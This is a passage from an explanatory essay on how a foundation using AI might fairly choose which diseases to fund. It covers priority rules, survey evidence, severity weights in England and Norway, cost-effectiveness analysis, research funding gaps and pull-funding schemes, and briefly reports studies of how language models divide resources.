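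This rule selects the programme with the largest total among those that leave nobody below the floor, so the choice depends heavily on how high the floor is. In the earlier example of programmes W, T and P, the foundation would choose T with a floor of 40 points, W with a floor of 42 and P with a floor of 45. Two trustees who both support "a floor plus growth" could therefore disagree about every grant if they set the floor at different heights.

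The two sets of results are compatible. A person who wants a floor but must choose between helping the most disadvantaged and maximising the harvest may well choose the first, since it comes closer to guaranteeing a minimum. The 75% in the tree game therefore probably includes many people who would have preferred a mixed rule. Schokkaert and Tarroux also report that in a large and varied group of Germans, half chose equal shares, 40% chose maximin and 10% chose the largest total, so other groups may not share the students' preference for a floor.

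### How much total health people would give up

Surveys about health come closer to the choice between the heart drug and the parasite drug. Studies that compare medical treatments usually add up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life weighted by health) and count each one equally, whoever gains it. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, survey respondents almost unanimously reject this equal weighting and want some patients' QALYs to count for more.

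To estimate how much weight people give to equality, researchers describe two distributions of health, one with a larger total and one more equal, and ask which is better. They measure that weight as the value of e in Atkinson's formula that fits the answers. When people differ only in health, the estimates lie between 1 and 10. When the less healthy people are also poorer, the estimates are usually much higher, and one study's estimate was 29.

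Suppose the poor can expect 60 healthy years and the rich 75. A small gain in health for a poor person then counts 1.25 times as much as the same gain for a rich person if e is 1, about 9 times as much if e is 10, and about 650 times as much if e is 29. Few respondents would probably accept the last figure if someone spelled it out. In two small studies, researchers told people more about the implications of their answers or showed them a video of arguments on both sides. Concern for equality fell, but e was still around 10. In other studies, researchers could not estimate e because respondents sometimes judged an outcome worse when somebody's health improved. That judgement is open to the levelling-down objection.

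People's answers also depend on the role they are given. In a survey of 300 people in the Barcelona area, some respondents valued states of health behind a veil of ignorance, while others decided as outsiders which patients to treat. The outsiders cared more about preventing deaths. Schokkaert and Tarroux find similar differences in many other settings. The veil experiments are therefore a limited guide for a foundation, whose trustees are outsiders who will never need the parasite drug.

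A Finnish survey shows how much wording can matter. Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked a representative sample about taxing high earners to help low earners when part of the money would be lost. Most people refused, even in a version where, by the formula, someone with an e of 0.5 would accept the transfer if about half of the money arrived. That puts the typical respondent's e below 0.5. But when the same people compared two sets of wages, they preferred the more equal set even when average income was so much lower that their choice implied an e above 3. They may have refused the tax because they distrusted the tax system or thought high earners deserved to keep what they had earned.

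Many people also reject the Pigou–Dalton principle, on which the priority view depends. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in several countries whether a community with incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 would be better off if the person with 7 gave one unit to the person with 4. Across questions like this, only 47% of answers agreed with the principle, and agreement fell to 33% when the researchers stated it in words. One likely reason is that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the second poorest. The principle concerns well-being, but the students were judging incomes, so opposing the transfer is consistent with the priority view if the wider gap makes the poorest person's life worse.

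People also care about why somebody is worse off. In an experiment by Ingvild Almås and colleagues, one of two workers received $6 and the other nothing, and an outsider could redistribute the money. When the worker who received the money had been chosen at random, about 80% of Norwegians and 55% of Americans split it equally. When the more productive worker had received it, only 35% of Norwegians did. None of the rules from widest distribution to maximin takes the reason for an inequality into account. That reason could still affect public support for sharing AI's profits, since people may disagree about whether AI companies earned them.

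### How language models divide scarce resources

Researchers have also begun to test how language models, the systems behind chatbots, divide benefits. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. They treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. Giving tasks to the most able recipients raised the return (correct answers relative to cost) but left others with little. The table compares some of the 20 models with simple rules.

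| Who or what chose the recipient | Equality (1 = equal shares) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Rule: one of the recipients with the highest returns | 0.25 | 122.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean towards utilitarianism. That seems generous, because GPT-5 produced far more inequality than the fewest-tasks rule for a return only 14% higher, and no model reached 60% of what the simplest efficiency rule achieved. Some of the inequality may come from poor allocation rather than a preference for the largest total, especially as the models saw only the three most recent rounds. Their behaviour was also easy to change. Limiting the length of their answers made them favour efficiency more,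 while threats or temptations in the instructions made them share more equally.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares how four older models divided goods among people who valued them differently with earlier human answers. People often chose the division that made everyone's satisfaction as equal as possible. The models rarely did, and more often proposed divisions in which nobody would prefer another person's share. But when choosing from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the division with the most equal satisfaction. The models may have struggled to work out such a division themselves, so their proposals are weak evidence of what they favour. When not told to be fair, they tended to maximise total satisfaction.

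Medical cases produced a different pattern. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 realistic dilemmas about patients with rare diseases, each with two medically defensible options. All the models favoured options that promoted justice over those that promoted the patient's benefit or wishes, mostly justice in the sense of equal shares, with little regard for who was sickest. The models leaned towards justice when a committee was deciding, the patient's benefit when doctors were, and the patient's wishes when the patient was. Committees decided in about 60% of the cases where the decision-maker was clear, so the overall preference for justice partly reflects the choice of cases.

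Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might come close to impartiality without any veil, because it has learned from the writings of many kinds of people and has no social position of its own. Neuman also warns that a model may only average its sources or repeat the answers that its training rewarded. The results of these tests are a problem for Neuman's suggestion, because an impartial judge should not change its mind about a patient because a committee has replaced a doctor, unless that change is morally relevant. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, came out in 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

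### What majority opinion can show

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that philosophers have failed to agree about justice because each reasons from a single life's experience, and that a rule has some moral authority if many different people agree on it under impartial conditions. To rule out shared background as the explanation for such agreement, they compared Polish and North American students, who differed in their ambitions and attitudes to risk but made similar choices. Their experiments are better evidence than an ordinary poll, but Parfit's objection to the veil of ignorance still applies, because students who choose a floor to protect their own payoff haven't shown that it is fair to anyone else.

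Schokkaert and Tarroux make the weaker claim that other people's judgements are a useful check on philosophers' intuitions. Philosophers test principles against their intuitions about cases, and the intuitions of well-paid professors may be biased. But a view doesn't become right because most people hold it, and Neuman gives the example of a popular policy that discriminates against a minority. On their approach, the widespread rejection of the Pigou–Dalton principle is a reason to examine whether being left behind harms the poorest, but abandoning the principle would take a further argument.

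Governments need public support to tax and spend, but agreement on the aim may not be enough to secure it. When Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave Americans accurate information about inequality, people became more concerned about it, but their support for most redistributive policies hardly changed, apparently because they distrusted the government.

In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel call their study a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in one country. They think everyone affected by AI should have a say in its rules, and that experiments can't replace democratic decisions. The British participants were dividing trees among four players, so their answers are little evidence of how they would divide AI's gains between Britain and Chad, or of what people in Chad would choose.

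## Identifying the worst-off

The players in the British tree game could see who was worst off because some fields had few trees, but real lives are harder to rank. Someone has to pick a measure of how badly off people are before applying a rule that puts the worst-off first to the child in Zurich with a rare genetic disorder and the farmer in Chad with a parasite. The table includes both of them, along with a girl who will soon die of malaria and an old woman in severe pain. Its figures are invented, and health runs from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health), the reverse of the scale used for DALYs.

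| Person | Spending per day | Health today | Healthy years over the whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in Zurich, aged 6, who will die at 10 | $100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Farmer in Chad, aged 45, who will die at 62 | $2 | 0.8 | 56 |
| Girl in Chad, aged 2, who will die at 3 | $2.50 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Woman in Zurich, aged 80, who will die at 82 | $100 | 0.3 | 72 |

The farmer is worst off by income, the old woman by present health, and the girl by healthy years over a whole life. The child in Zurich is second from the bottom on both health measures, so a funder that considered only health could in good faith help him before the farmer.

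### Income, present health and whole lives

Income is the easiest of these to measure for large populations. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. More than half of them live in nine economies. The Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of people this poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or conflict-affected places, or in both.

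The number of people counted as extremely poor depends on where the poverty line is set. In June 2025, the World Bank (2025) raised the line from $2.15 to $3 a day and brought in new price data and surveys. These changes raised its estimate for 2022 from 713 million to 838 million people. The older figure of nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty uses the lower line. People with the same income can also have different standards of living. A farmer with a parasite needs more than $2 a day to live as well as a healthy neighbour does on $2.

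Judging people by their present health changes who counts as worst-off. Worldwide, life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2023 but healthy life expectancy was only 62.8, according to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). The gap of about ten years tends to be wider in rich countries, where more people survive for decades with chronic illness. A funder that ranked people by present health alone could easily spend much of its money in those countries.

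Over whole lives, the worst-off are the children who die youngest. UN agencies estimate that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns (WHO, *Progress in reducing child deaths slows*, 2026). The report behind that estimate, UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), shows that the burden is heaviest in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia. Life expectancy ranges from 83 years in high-income regions to 62 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Health Policy Watch's coverage of the Global Burden of Disease study.

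The same person is sometimes among the worst-off by more than one measure. The girl in Chad is both very poor and about to die young, so a funder that can help children like her has less need to decide whether income or length of life matters more.

### Fair innings and its critics

Judged by whole lives, the girl is far worse off than the old woman, even though the girl is healthy today and the woman is in severe pain. The philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams discussed this idea as the "fair innings" argument, named after a batter's turn in cricket. On this view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, say 70 years. Someone who dies earlier has missed part of what she was due, and any years beyond that span are a bonus.

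A utilitarian would also treat the girl's malaria before the woman's pain, because a malaria drug might add 60 healthy years, while painkillers that raised the woman's health from 0.3 to 0.8 for two years would add only one. A case where both have the same need tests the argument better. Suppose both are dying and will spend their last day in equal pain, and a nurse has one dose of morphine. On the fair innings view, the girl should have it. Under Atkinson's formula at e = 1, an hour of relief for her counts 24 times as much as an hour for the woman, because she has had 3 healthy years and the woman has had 72.

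Many people would hesitate over that number. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie argued that priority should also go to people who are badly off at a particular time, since a happy youth does not ease agony at 80. That seems right about pain. It suggests that a funder should compare whole lives when offering extra years and present suffering when offering relief. Many treatments provide both, and would need some mixture of the two comparisons.

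Harris raised a different objection, that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life. Taken strictly, this means a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 20 and 80, has no reason to choose the younger one, which is hard to believe.

The fair innings argument also implies that men are worse off than women, because their life expectancy is lower (71.5 years versus 76.3, according to Health Policy Watch). Williams concluded that men were missing out. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to explain why a short life would matter less for a man.

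Newborns are another difficulty, because a simple count of years lived puts them ahead of everybody else. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that death is less bad for a newborn than for a young adult, because the newborn has little psychological connection with the person she would become. Newborns account for nearly half of deaths among children under five, so a funder's view of this argument could determine whether it starts with care at birth or with diseases of later childhood.

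### Persons, households and countries

Poverty surveys usually record what a household spends and divide it by the number of members. If the men in a family eat first, a hungry daughter may not be counted as poor, because her family's average spending is above the poverty line.

The United Nations Development Programme's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* has nearly the opposite fault, because it can count people as poor for what others in their household lack. It uses ten weighted indicators, including nutrition, schooling and drinking water, and everybody in a household counts as poor if its deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight. An undernourished grandmother (one sixth) and a child out of school (one sixth) are enough to make a family of seven poor, including a well-fed father. On this measure, 1.2 billion people in 108 countries are poor. Over half are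 children, more than eight in ten live in rural areas, and 616 million live in sub-Saharan Africa.

Country averages hide more inequality than household averages do. Suppose that 10 million of a country's 100 million people live on $2 a day and the rest on $20, which makes the average $18.20. In a neighbouring country, everybody lives on $5. A donor that ranks countries by average income will start with the neighbour, where nobody is below the $3 line, and miss the 10 million people below it in the first country.

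Real donors could make the same mistake on a large scale. UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* found that 740 million of 1.1 billion poor people lived in middle-income countries, which the University of Oxford's *Climate action must leave no one behind* calls the "hidden epicentre of poverty". According to the World Bank, more than a third of people in extreme poverty live in highly unequal economies.

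A donor could instead work only in the countries that the UN lists as least developed. Of those 1.1 billion people, 560 million live there, according to the Committee for Development Policy's *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (2026). Some of these countries, such as Tanzania, are also middle-income. Nearly half the residents of least developed countries are poor, compared with 11.4% elsewhere. Focusing on these countries therefore makes poor people easier to find but leaves out about half of them. Data on smaller areas would help, and UNDP now publishes estimates for 1,360 regions in 100 countries.

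### Before or after other people's help

A person with type 1 diabetes may live nearly as long as her neighbours in Oslo, where she gets insulin, but would soon die in a village without it. Whether diabetes makes someone one of the worst-off therefore depends on whether the funder takes into account the treatment that others will provide.

It makes sense to judge who is worst-off after counting the help people are likely to get anyway, because that help will change their lives whatever the funder does. Suppose people in one village have 20 healthy years ahead of them and people in another have 30, but another charity is 90% likely to raise the first village's figure to 45. People in the first village can then expect 42.5 healthy years on average, so the second village is worse off.

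This reasoning can go wrong if the charities don't talk to each other. Each may expect the other to help the first village, and both may go to the second. A funder should also count only the help that will come. If a government ought to provide insulin but won't, the patient still doesn't have it.

### How Norway and England weigh severity

Norway and England both give extra weight to badly off patients when deciding which treatments to fund. They call how badly off a patient is "severity" and judge it by her prospects under current care. E is the number of healthy years that people of her age can usually expect, and C is the number she can expect under that care.

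- Absolute shortfall is the number of healthy years lost, E − C.
- Proportional shortfall is the share of remaining healthy years lost, (E − C) ÷ E.

These can rank the same two patients in opposite orders, as in this invented case:

| Patient | E | C | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 25 | 22 | 9 | 13 years | 59% |
| Man of 80 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 5.3 years | 96% |

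The woman loses more than twice as many years as the man, but he loses nearly all of his remaining years. Absolute shortfall favours the young, who have more years to lose, while proportional shortfall lets old people count as worst-off too.

In England the decision falls to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new treatments. It uses both measures, with cut-offs that the OHE, a health economics research organisation, sets out:

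| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 12 | under 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE applies the higher one. The woman gets 1.2 because of her absolute shortfall, and the man gets 1.7 because of his proportional shortfall. The NHS could therefore pay about 40% more for a healthy year for him than for her. *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines* (Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues) reports that NICE currently uses these weights.

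NICE also discounts future years, counting a year less the further away it is. *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) includes this discounting in the definition of both shortfalls. At NICE's usual rate of 3.5% a year, a child who loses 70 healthy years has a shortfall of about 26, while an old man who loses 7 has a shortfall of about 6. Discounting therefore reduces the child's loss from ten times the man's to about four times.

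Norway came close to adopting the fair innings view. In 2014 a committee under Ole Frithjof Norheim, the co-editor of *Prioritarianism in Practice*, proposed giving priority to people who lose the most health over a lifetime. *A new proposal for priority setting in Norway* gives the committee's goal as "the greatest number of healthy life years for all, fairly distributed". Critics dismissed the proposal, and the Norwegian government had a second group, under Jon Magnussen, reconsider severity. That group saw practical difficulties and objections of principle in counting losses from birth, and in 2015 it recommended using absolute shortfall counted from the present.

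Severity is now one of Norway's three criteria, along with benefit and resource use, according to the 2025 update of the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Submission guidelines For Single Technology Assessment of Medicinal Products* (2018). Magnussen's group suggested weights rising from 1 to 3, but Norwegian decision-makers weigh the three criteria together case by case, whereas NICE applies a fixed multiplier. Under absolute shortfall, the 25-year-old woman would come before the 80-year-old man.

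The parasite drug is a better choice than the heart drug only if a villager's year counts more than twice as much as a heart patient's. Even if heart patients got no extra weight, England's top weight of 1.7 would be too low to change the choice, but a weight of 3 would be high enough.

Neither country's measure of severity includes income or past ill health. A woman who has been ill since birth gets the same weight as one who fell ill last week, if they have the same age and prospects. That may be tolerable within one national health service, but it is a poor fit for a foundation choosing between people in Zurich and Chad, because it ignores poverty and past suffering.

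### Picking the measure to suit the project

A funder with a favourite project can nearly always find some measure on which the people it helps are the worst-off. For example, a company whose models are good at genetics might define the worst-off as patients with no approved treatment. That definition would put a man with an incurable twitch ahead of a child dying of malaria, because malaria drugs exist.

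This can happen without bad faith. *NICE's new methods* recounts that NICE was criticised in the late 2000s for rejecting several life-extending cancer drugs, and then adopted a general rule giving extra weight to treatments at the end of life. In January 2022 NICE replaced that rule with the severity weights, aiming to keep the overall cost about the same. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues compare the two systems in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*. Keeping costs level is a sensible aim for a health service, but it doesn't determine how much more a severely ill patient's year should count. The OHE also criticises NICE for explaining little about how it chose the cut-offs and weights. One recommendation from a public dialogue that NICE ran was to test whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values.

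An outsider can look for this failure by checking whether the funder recorded its measure before seeing the list of projects. If there is no dated record, the next best test is to apply the measure to the projects the funder turned down. A funder that chose the heart drug because its patients "face early death" should have to say how the parasite patients scored on the same measure. It also helps to rank all the projects separately by income, present health and lifetime health. A project that comes first on only one of these isn't necessarily a bad choice, but the funder should then justify using that measure.

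Switching measures from one grant to the next is also a warning sign. A funder can have good reasons to switch, such as better data, but it should then rescore its earlier candidates with the new measure. If Anthropic publishes its reasoning as planned, readers could run the same checks on its choice of polio, HPV and pre-eclampsia.

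## Choosing which diseases AI research should address

A foundation that has chosen a rule and a measure of who is worst off still has to pick a disease. Before it can apply the rule, it needs to estimate for each disease how much of the burden a new treatment could remove, how likely the research is to succeed, how much each patient would gain, what the work would cost, and how much of the benefit others would have paid for anyway.

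Suppose the foundation can afford one of three projects, each costing $200 million: a drug for dementia, a vaccine against malaria, or a drug for a rare disease that kills children at about age ten. All the figures are invented.

| | Dementia drug | Malaria vaccine | Rare-disease drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saved from illness or death if it works | 1,250,000 | 25,000 | 2,000 |
| DALYs averted per person | 2 | 60 | 50 |
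| DALYs averted if it works | 2,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Expected DALYs averted | 500,000 | 450,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance that others would fund it anyway | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Added DALYs averted | 100,000 | 405,000 | 28,500 |
| Cost per added DALY | $2,000 | $494 | $7,018 |

The dementia drug is slightly better on the total-benefit view, which compares only expected DALYs. The vaccine is better on the priority view if a year for a child who would have died of malaria counts at least 11% more than a year for a dementia patient. If the children would otherwise have had three healthy years and the dementia patients have already had seventy, an e of about 0.03 gives a small gain to a child 11% more weight. But the vaccine gives each child sixty years, and each further year counts for less as the child's total grows, so averaging 11% more weight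 over all sixty requires an e of about 0.11.

The likely behaviour of other funders matters much more here. A successful dementia drug would earn a lot of money in rich countries, so someone else will probably pay for the research. Allowing for that cuts the drug's gain to a quarter of the malaria vaccine's, and utilitarians and prioritarians now both favour the vaccine. The rare-disease drug would come first only if a year for one of its patients counted about 14 times as much as a year for a child with malaria. If the children with malaria die even younger than those patients, no degree of priority for the worse-off can justify that weight when well-being is measured over whole lives.

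Trials for rare diseases are often small, so the rare-disease drug project might cost less. If it cost $20 million instead of $200 million, a weight of about 1.4 would be enough to justify it. That weight is plausible if the disease is so disabling that its patients have hardly had a healthy year.

Under widest distribution, the ranking of the projects depends on who counts as a beneficiary. If only people saved from illness or death count, the dementia drug still comes first, with 50,000 expected extra beneficiaries against 6,750 for the vaccine. But a vaccine lowers the risk for every child who receives it, and if all those children count and there are 20 million of them, the vaccine would be far ahead.

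The estimate of what others would do is also the least certain in the table. Multiplying by the chance that nobody else pays assumes that two teams working on the same disease would succeed or fail together. If their chances were independent, two dementia projects with a 20% chance each would have a 36% chance of producing at least one success, so the foundation would add 16 percentage points even with another funder already at work. On that assumption, the dementia drug's added gain rises to 420,000 DALYs and the malaria vaccine's to about 437,000. The vaccine still ranks first, but a small change in any estimate could reverse the order. The teams' chances are probably partly linked, because teams often rely on the same biological theory, as many dementia researchers did with the protein amyloid.

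### Cost-effectiveness analysis

Cost-effectiveness analysis, the standard way of comparing health projects, is based on dividing cost by DALYs averted. The analyst lists the options, including making no change, and estimates what each would cost and how many DALYs it would avert over the same period. She then compares each option with the next cheapest one, dividing the extra cost by the extra DALYs averted.

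A drug's average cost per DALY averted can hide a bad purchase. Suppose a ministry spends $100,000 on an old drug that averts 1,000 DALYs, and a new drug would cost $400,000 and avert 1,500. The new drug averages $267 per DALY, but the extra 500 DALYs cost $300,000, or $600 each. If bed nets would avert a DALY for $300, the ministry should keep the old drug and spend the other $300,000 on nets, which would avert 1,000 more DALYs instead of 500.

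The same test applies to research. At $494 per added DALY, the malaria vaccine is the best of the three projects, but nets cost less, at $300. The comparison depends on how many years are counted, because nets wear out while a vaccine can go on protecting new generations. If the 1.5 million DALYs covered only the vaccine's first ten years, counting another ten at the same rate would halve its cost per DALY to $247, less than that of nets. This calculation leaves out the cost of making and delivering the doses.

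A cost per DALY doesn't depend on who the patients are. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis takes account of who they are, and also estimates who loses when the money comes out of other services. Suppose a health ministry serves a million poor people, who can each expect 50 healthy years of life, and a million rich people, who can each expect 70. It can buy either a hospital drug or a village vaccination programme for the same price.

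The analyst starts from those lifetime figures and estimates how many healthy years each option would add in each group, given who has the disease and who would get treatment. She then subtracts the healthy years each group would lose from cuts elsewhere.

| Healthy years | Poor group | Rich group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from hospital drug | 100,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Gain from vaccination | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
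| Loss from cuts that pay for either | −200,000 | −100,000 | −300,000 |
| Net effect of hospital drug | −100,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Net effect of vaccination | 300,000 | −100,000 | 200,000 |

The drug would rank first in an ordinary analysis. A distributional analyst gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, usually with Atkinson's formula, in which a higher value of e means more weight. At e = 1, a year for a poor person counts 1.4 times as much as a year for a rich one, so the drug scores 260,000 and vaccination 320,000. Vaccination ranks first once e is above about 0.66.

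Analysts often report the result as the number of healthy years that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had that number. At e = 1, the starting distribution is as good as everyone having 59.16 healthy years, although the average is 60. The drug raises the 59.16 figure by 0.11 years, and vaccination raises it by 0.13.

The cuts are the same for both options, so they can't affect the choice between them. But counting them shows that the drug would leave the poor worse off than buying nothing, which a single cost per DALY would not show. A ministry using only severity weights like England's would also miss this, because those weights apply only to the patients who gain and leave out the people who lose a service.

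The method needs data that many poor countries lack, especially on how long people in different income groups live in good health. An analyst who has to guess those figures can still try several guesses and check whether the recommendation stays the same.

### Where the burden and the research money are

The three-disease example assumes that malaria causes a large burden and that other funders are less likely to fund work on it. We can test both assumptions against real figures. The next table gives rounded Global Burden of Disease estimates for malaria, tuberculosis, dementia and cancer in 2021. Its figure for neglected tropical diseases, a group of about twenty infections and other conditions that mostly affect the poor, comes from a World Health Organization report, as summarised by the charity news service fundsforNGOs (2025).

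| | Burden (million DALYs a year) | Research money in 2023 | Research money per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | about 55 | about $0.7 billion | about $13 |
| Tuberculosis | about 47 | $0.8 billion | about $17 |
| Neglected tropical diseases | 14 | at most about $0.7 billion | at most about $50 |
| Dementia | about 36 | about $3.7 billion from one US agency | over $100 |
| Cancer | about 250 | about $7 billion from one US institute | over $28 |

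The figures for poor-country diseases cover worldwide research spending by governments, companies and charities, which the research group Impact Global Health surveys every year. Its *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that total spending on neglected diseases was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Spending on malaria rose by $60 million, or 9%, which implies a total of roughly $700 million. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis together received about two-thirds of all spending, while all the other individual diseases in the survey received about $700 million combined.

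The dementia and cancer figures, by contrast, count only funding from the US National Institutes of Health and its National Cancer Institute. Even so, dementia research received about eight times as much per DALY as malaria research. This difference fits the assumption that others would probably pay for the dementia drug, but it isn't enough to confirm a figure of 80%.

Despite their name, neglected tropical diseases as a group may receive more research money per DALY than malaria does, but the money is spread very unevenly among them. Six diseases in the survey received less than $2.5 million each, and trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. Doctors can already treat trachoma with a cheap antibiotic, so its patients may not need more research. Programmes that deliver existing treatments for these diseases have 30% less money than before COVID-19, and some donated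 medicines may expire unused, according to KBC's *WHO warns funding cuts threaten gains against neglected tropical diseases*.

Applied to the burden column, the rules would favour different diseases. In 2024, 1.41 billion people needed treatment or another intervention for a neglected tropical disease, so widest distribution favours this group of diseases. Divided evenly among those people, the burden of 14 million DALYs would be less than four days of healthy life a year each, although someone blinded by one of these diseases loses far more. Cancer has the largest total burden. Malaria has the strongest case on the priority view because it kills mostly young children in poor countries.

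The burden column doesn't show how much the next dollar would achieve, so none of this identifies the best grant. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) compares the $806 million spent on tuberculosis research with governments' agreed target of $5 billion a year. The gap shows that governments broke a promise, but not that $5 billion is the right amount. A new malaria vaccine would also have to improve on vaccines that already work. Impact Global Health attributes part of the recent fall in vaccine research to the success of those existing vaccines.

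### Why companies neglect diseases of the poor

In the late 1990s, doctors still treated sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, with an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it was unprofitable (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*).

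A company choosing between a million patients who can pay $5 each and 10,000 who can pay $5,000 each will earn ten times as much from the smaller group, even if both treatments do the same good per patient. Patients' poverty is only one reason companies earn less from an invention than it is worth. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, lists several others. Vaccines protect people who never buy them, imitators drive prices down, a few large government buyers can bargain prices below the cost of invention, and political pressure limits prices in a crisis. The think tank cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40.

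Patents protect inventors from imitation with a twenty-year monopoly, but the high prices that fund research also keep the product from people who could afford its manufacturing cost. *Freedom, Poverty, and Impact Rewards* (Pogge 2024) gives the example of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that cost $84,000 per course in the United States at its 2013 launch. In its first five years, it reached 5 million patients, while 66 million remained infected. Pogge adds that patent-holders have a perverse interest in continued infection, because eradicating a disease would end the market for its cure.

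Big drug companies spend $150 to $200 billion a year on research, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan estimates in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* reports that the industry's spending on neglected diseases fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is less than half of one per cent of Narasimhan's estimate.

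Better AI doesn't remove these incentives. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian aid and development at the UN's Global Pulse laboratory, imagines an AI system that is good at discovering drugs. Its owner would have the same reasons as today's companies to use it on diseases of the rich. Cheaper discovery should make some small markets worth entering, but drugs for patients who can pay almost nothing will stay unprofitable as long as trials cost tens of millions of dollars.

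### Paying for research or paying for results

Since about 2000, non-profit organisations called product development partnerships have done much of the work that companies avoid. They use drug companies' chemical libraries and expertise, and raise money from governments and foundations. One of them, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), worked with the company Sanofi to develop acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the drug in June 2026. Swissinfo reports that DNDi's hepatitis C drug initially sold for under $300 in Malaysia, where a patented drug for the same disease had cost $11,000.

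These partnerships are now short of money. Anderson reports that their funding for neglected diseases fell for five years in a row, reaching a record low in 2023, that the Gates Foundation cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter the next year, and that DNDi spent 23% less on research in 2025. At a summit in Berlin, Veronika von Messling of Germany's research ministry called them "an amazingly good deal" but warned that funders could no longer promise to keep good partnerships alive. The field also depends heavily on one donor. According to Impact Global Health's figures, the Gates Foundation provided 83% of philanthropic research money in 2023, which works out to about 18% of the money from all sources.

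Grants to partnerships are "push" funding, which pays for the attempt, whereas "pull" funding pays only for a result. One form of pull funding is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a stated specification, whoever makes it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. CGD reports that by 2020 the vaccines supported by the commitment had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

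Dividing $1.5 billion by 700,000 gives a little over $2,100 per life, but this figure excludes what others spent on buying and delivering the vaccines, and some children would have received them anyway. Because pneumococcal vaccines were already on sale in rich countries, the scheme is better evidence that a promise can bring an existing kind of vaccine to poor countries than that it can lead to a new one.

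CGD lists further schemes that donors could fund now. One would pay $60 million for a test that detects sepsis in newborns, at an estimated $39 per DALY. Another would pay $30 to $50 million each time someone showed that an existing drug works against a neglected disease. The estimates come from the schemes' designers, who are looking for funders, and CGD warns that the returns of different schemes aren't comparable. Pull funding also doesn't remove the risk of failure, so a company with a 30% chance of winning a prize will want the prize to be more than three times its research costs.

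Pogge's proposed Health Impact Fund would pay drug companies for improving health, whatever the disease. A company could register a new drug with the fund and give up its monopoly prices in return for ten annual payments. After that, anyone could make the drug. Each year the fund would divide a fixed sum among the registered drugs in proportion to how much each had improved health. Companies could still charge patent prices in rich countries that refused to contribute, which would give those countries a reason to join.

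Suppose the fund had $3 billion to distribute in a year and its products averted 30 million DALYs. It would pay $100 per DALY averted. A malaria vaccine that averted 1.5 million that year would earn $150 million, and a rare-disease drug that averted 5,000 would earn $500,000. If new products doubled the total, the rate would drop to $50. Fewer companies would then register, and the rate would recover as older products left.

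Pogge argues that this scheme improves on advance market commitments because donors needn't choose the disease, specify the product or set the price of a DALY. Companies would also profit from making sure that patients received and used their drugs. However, it is hard to measure how much each drug contributes when bed nets, nurses and a vaccine all reduce malaria in the same district. Buchanan and colleagues doubted that companies would trust governments to keep paying, and recent aid cuts support that doubt. Pogge suggests starting with a pilot of about $120 million, shared among four projects.

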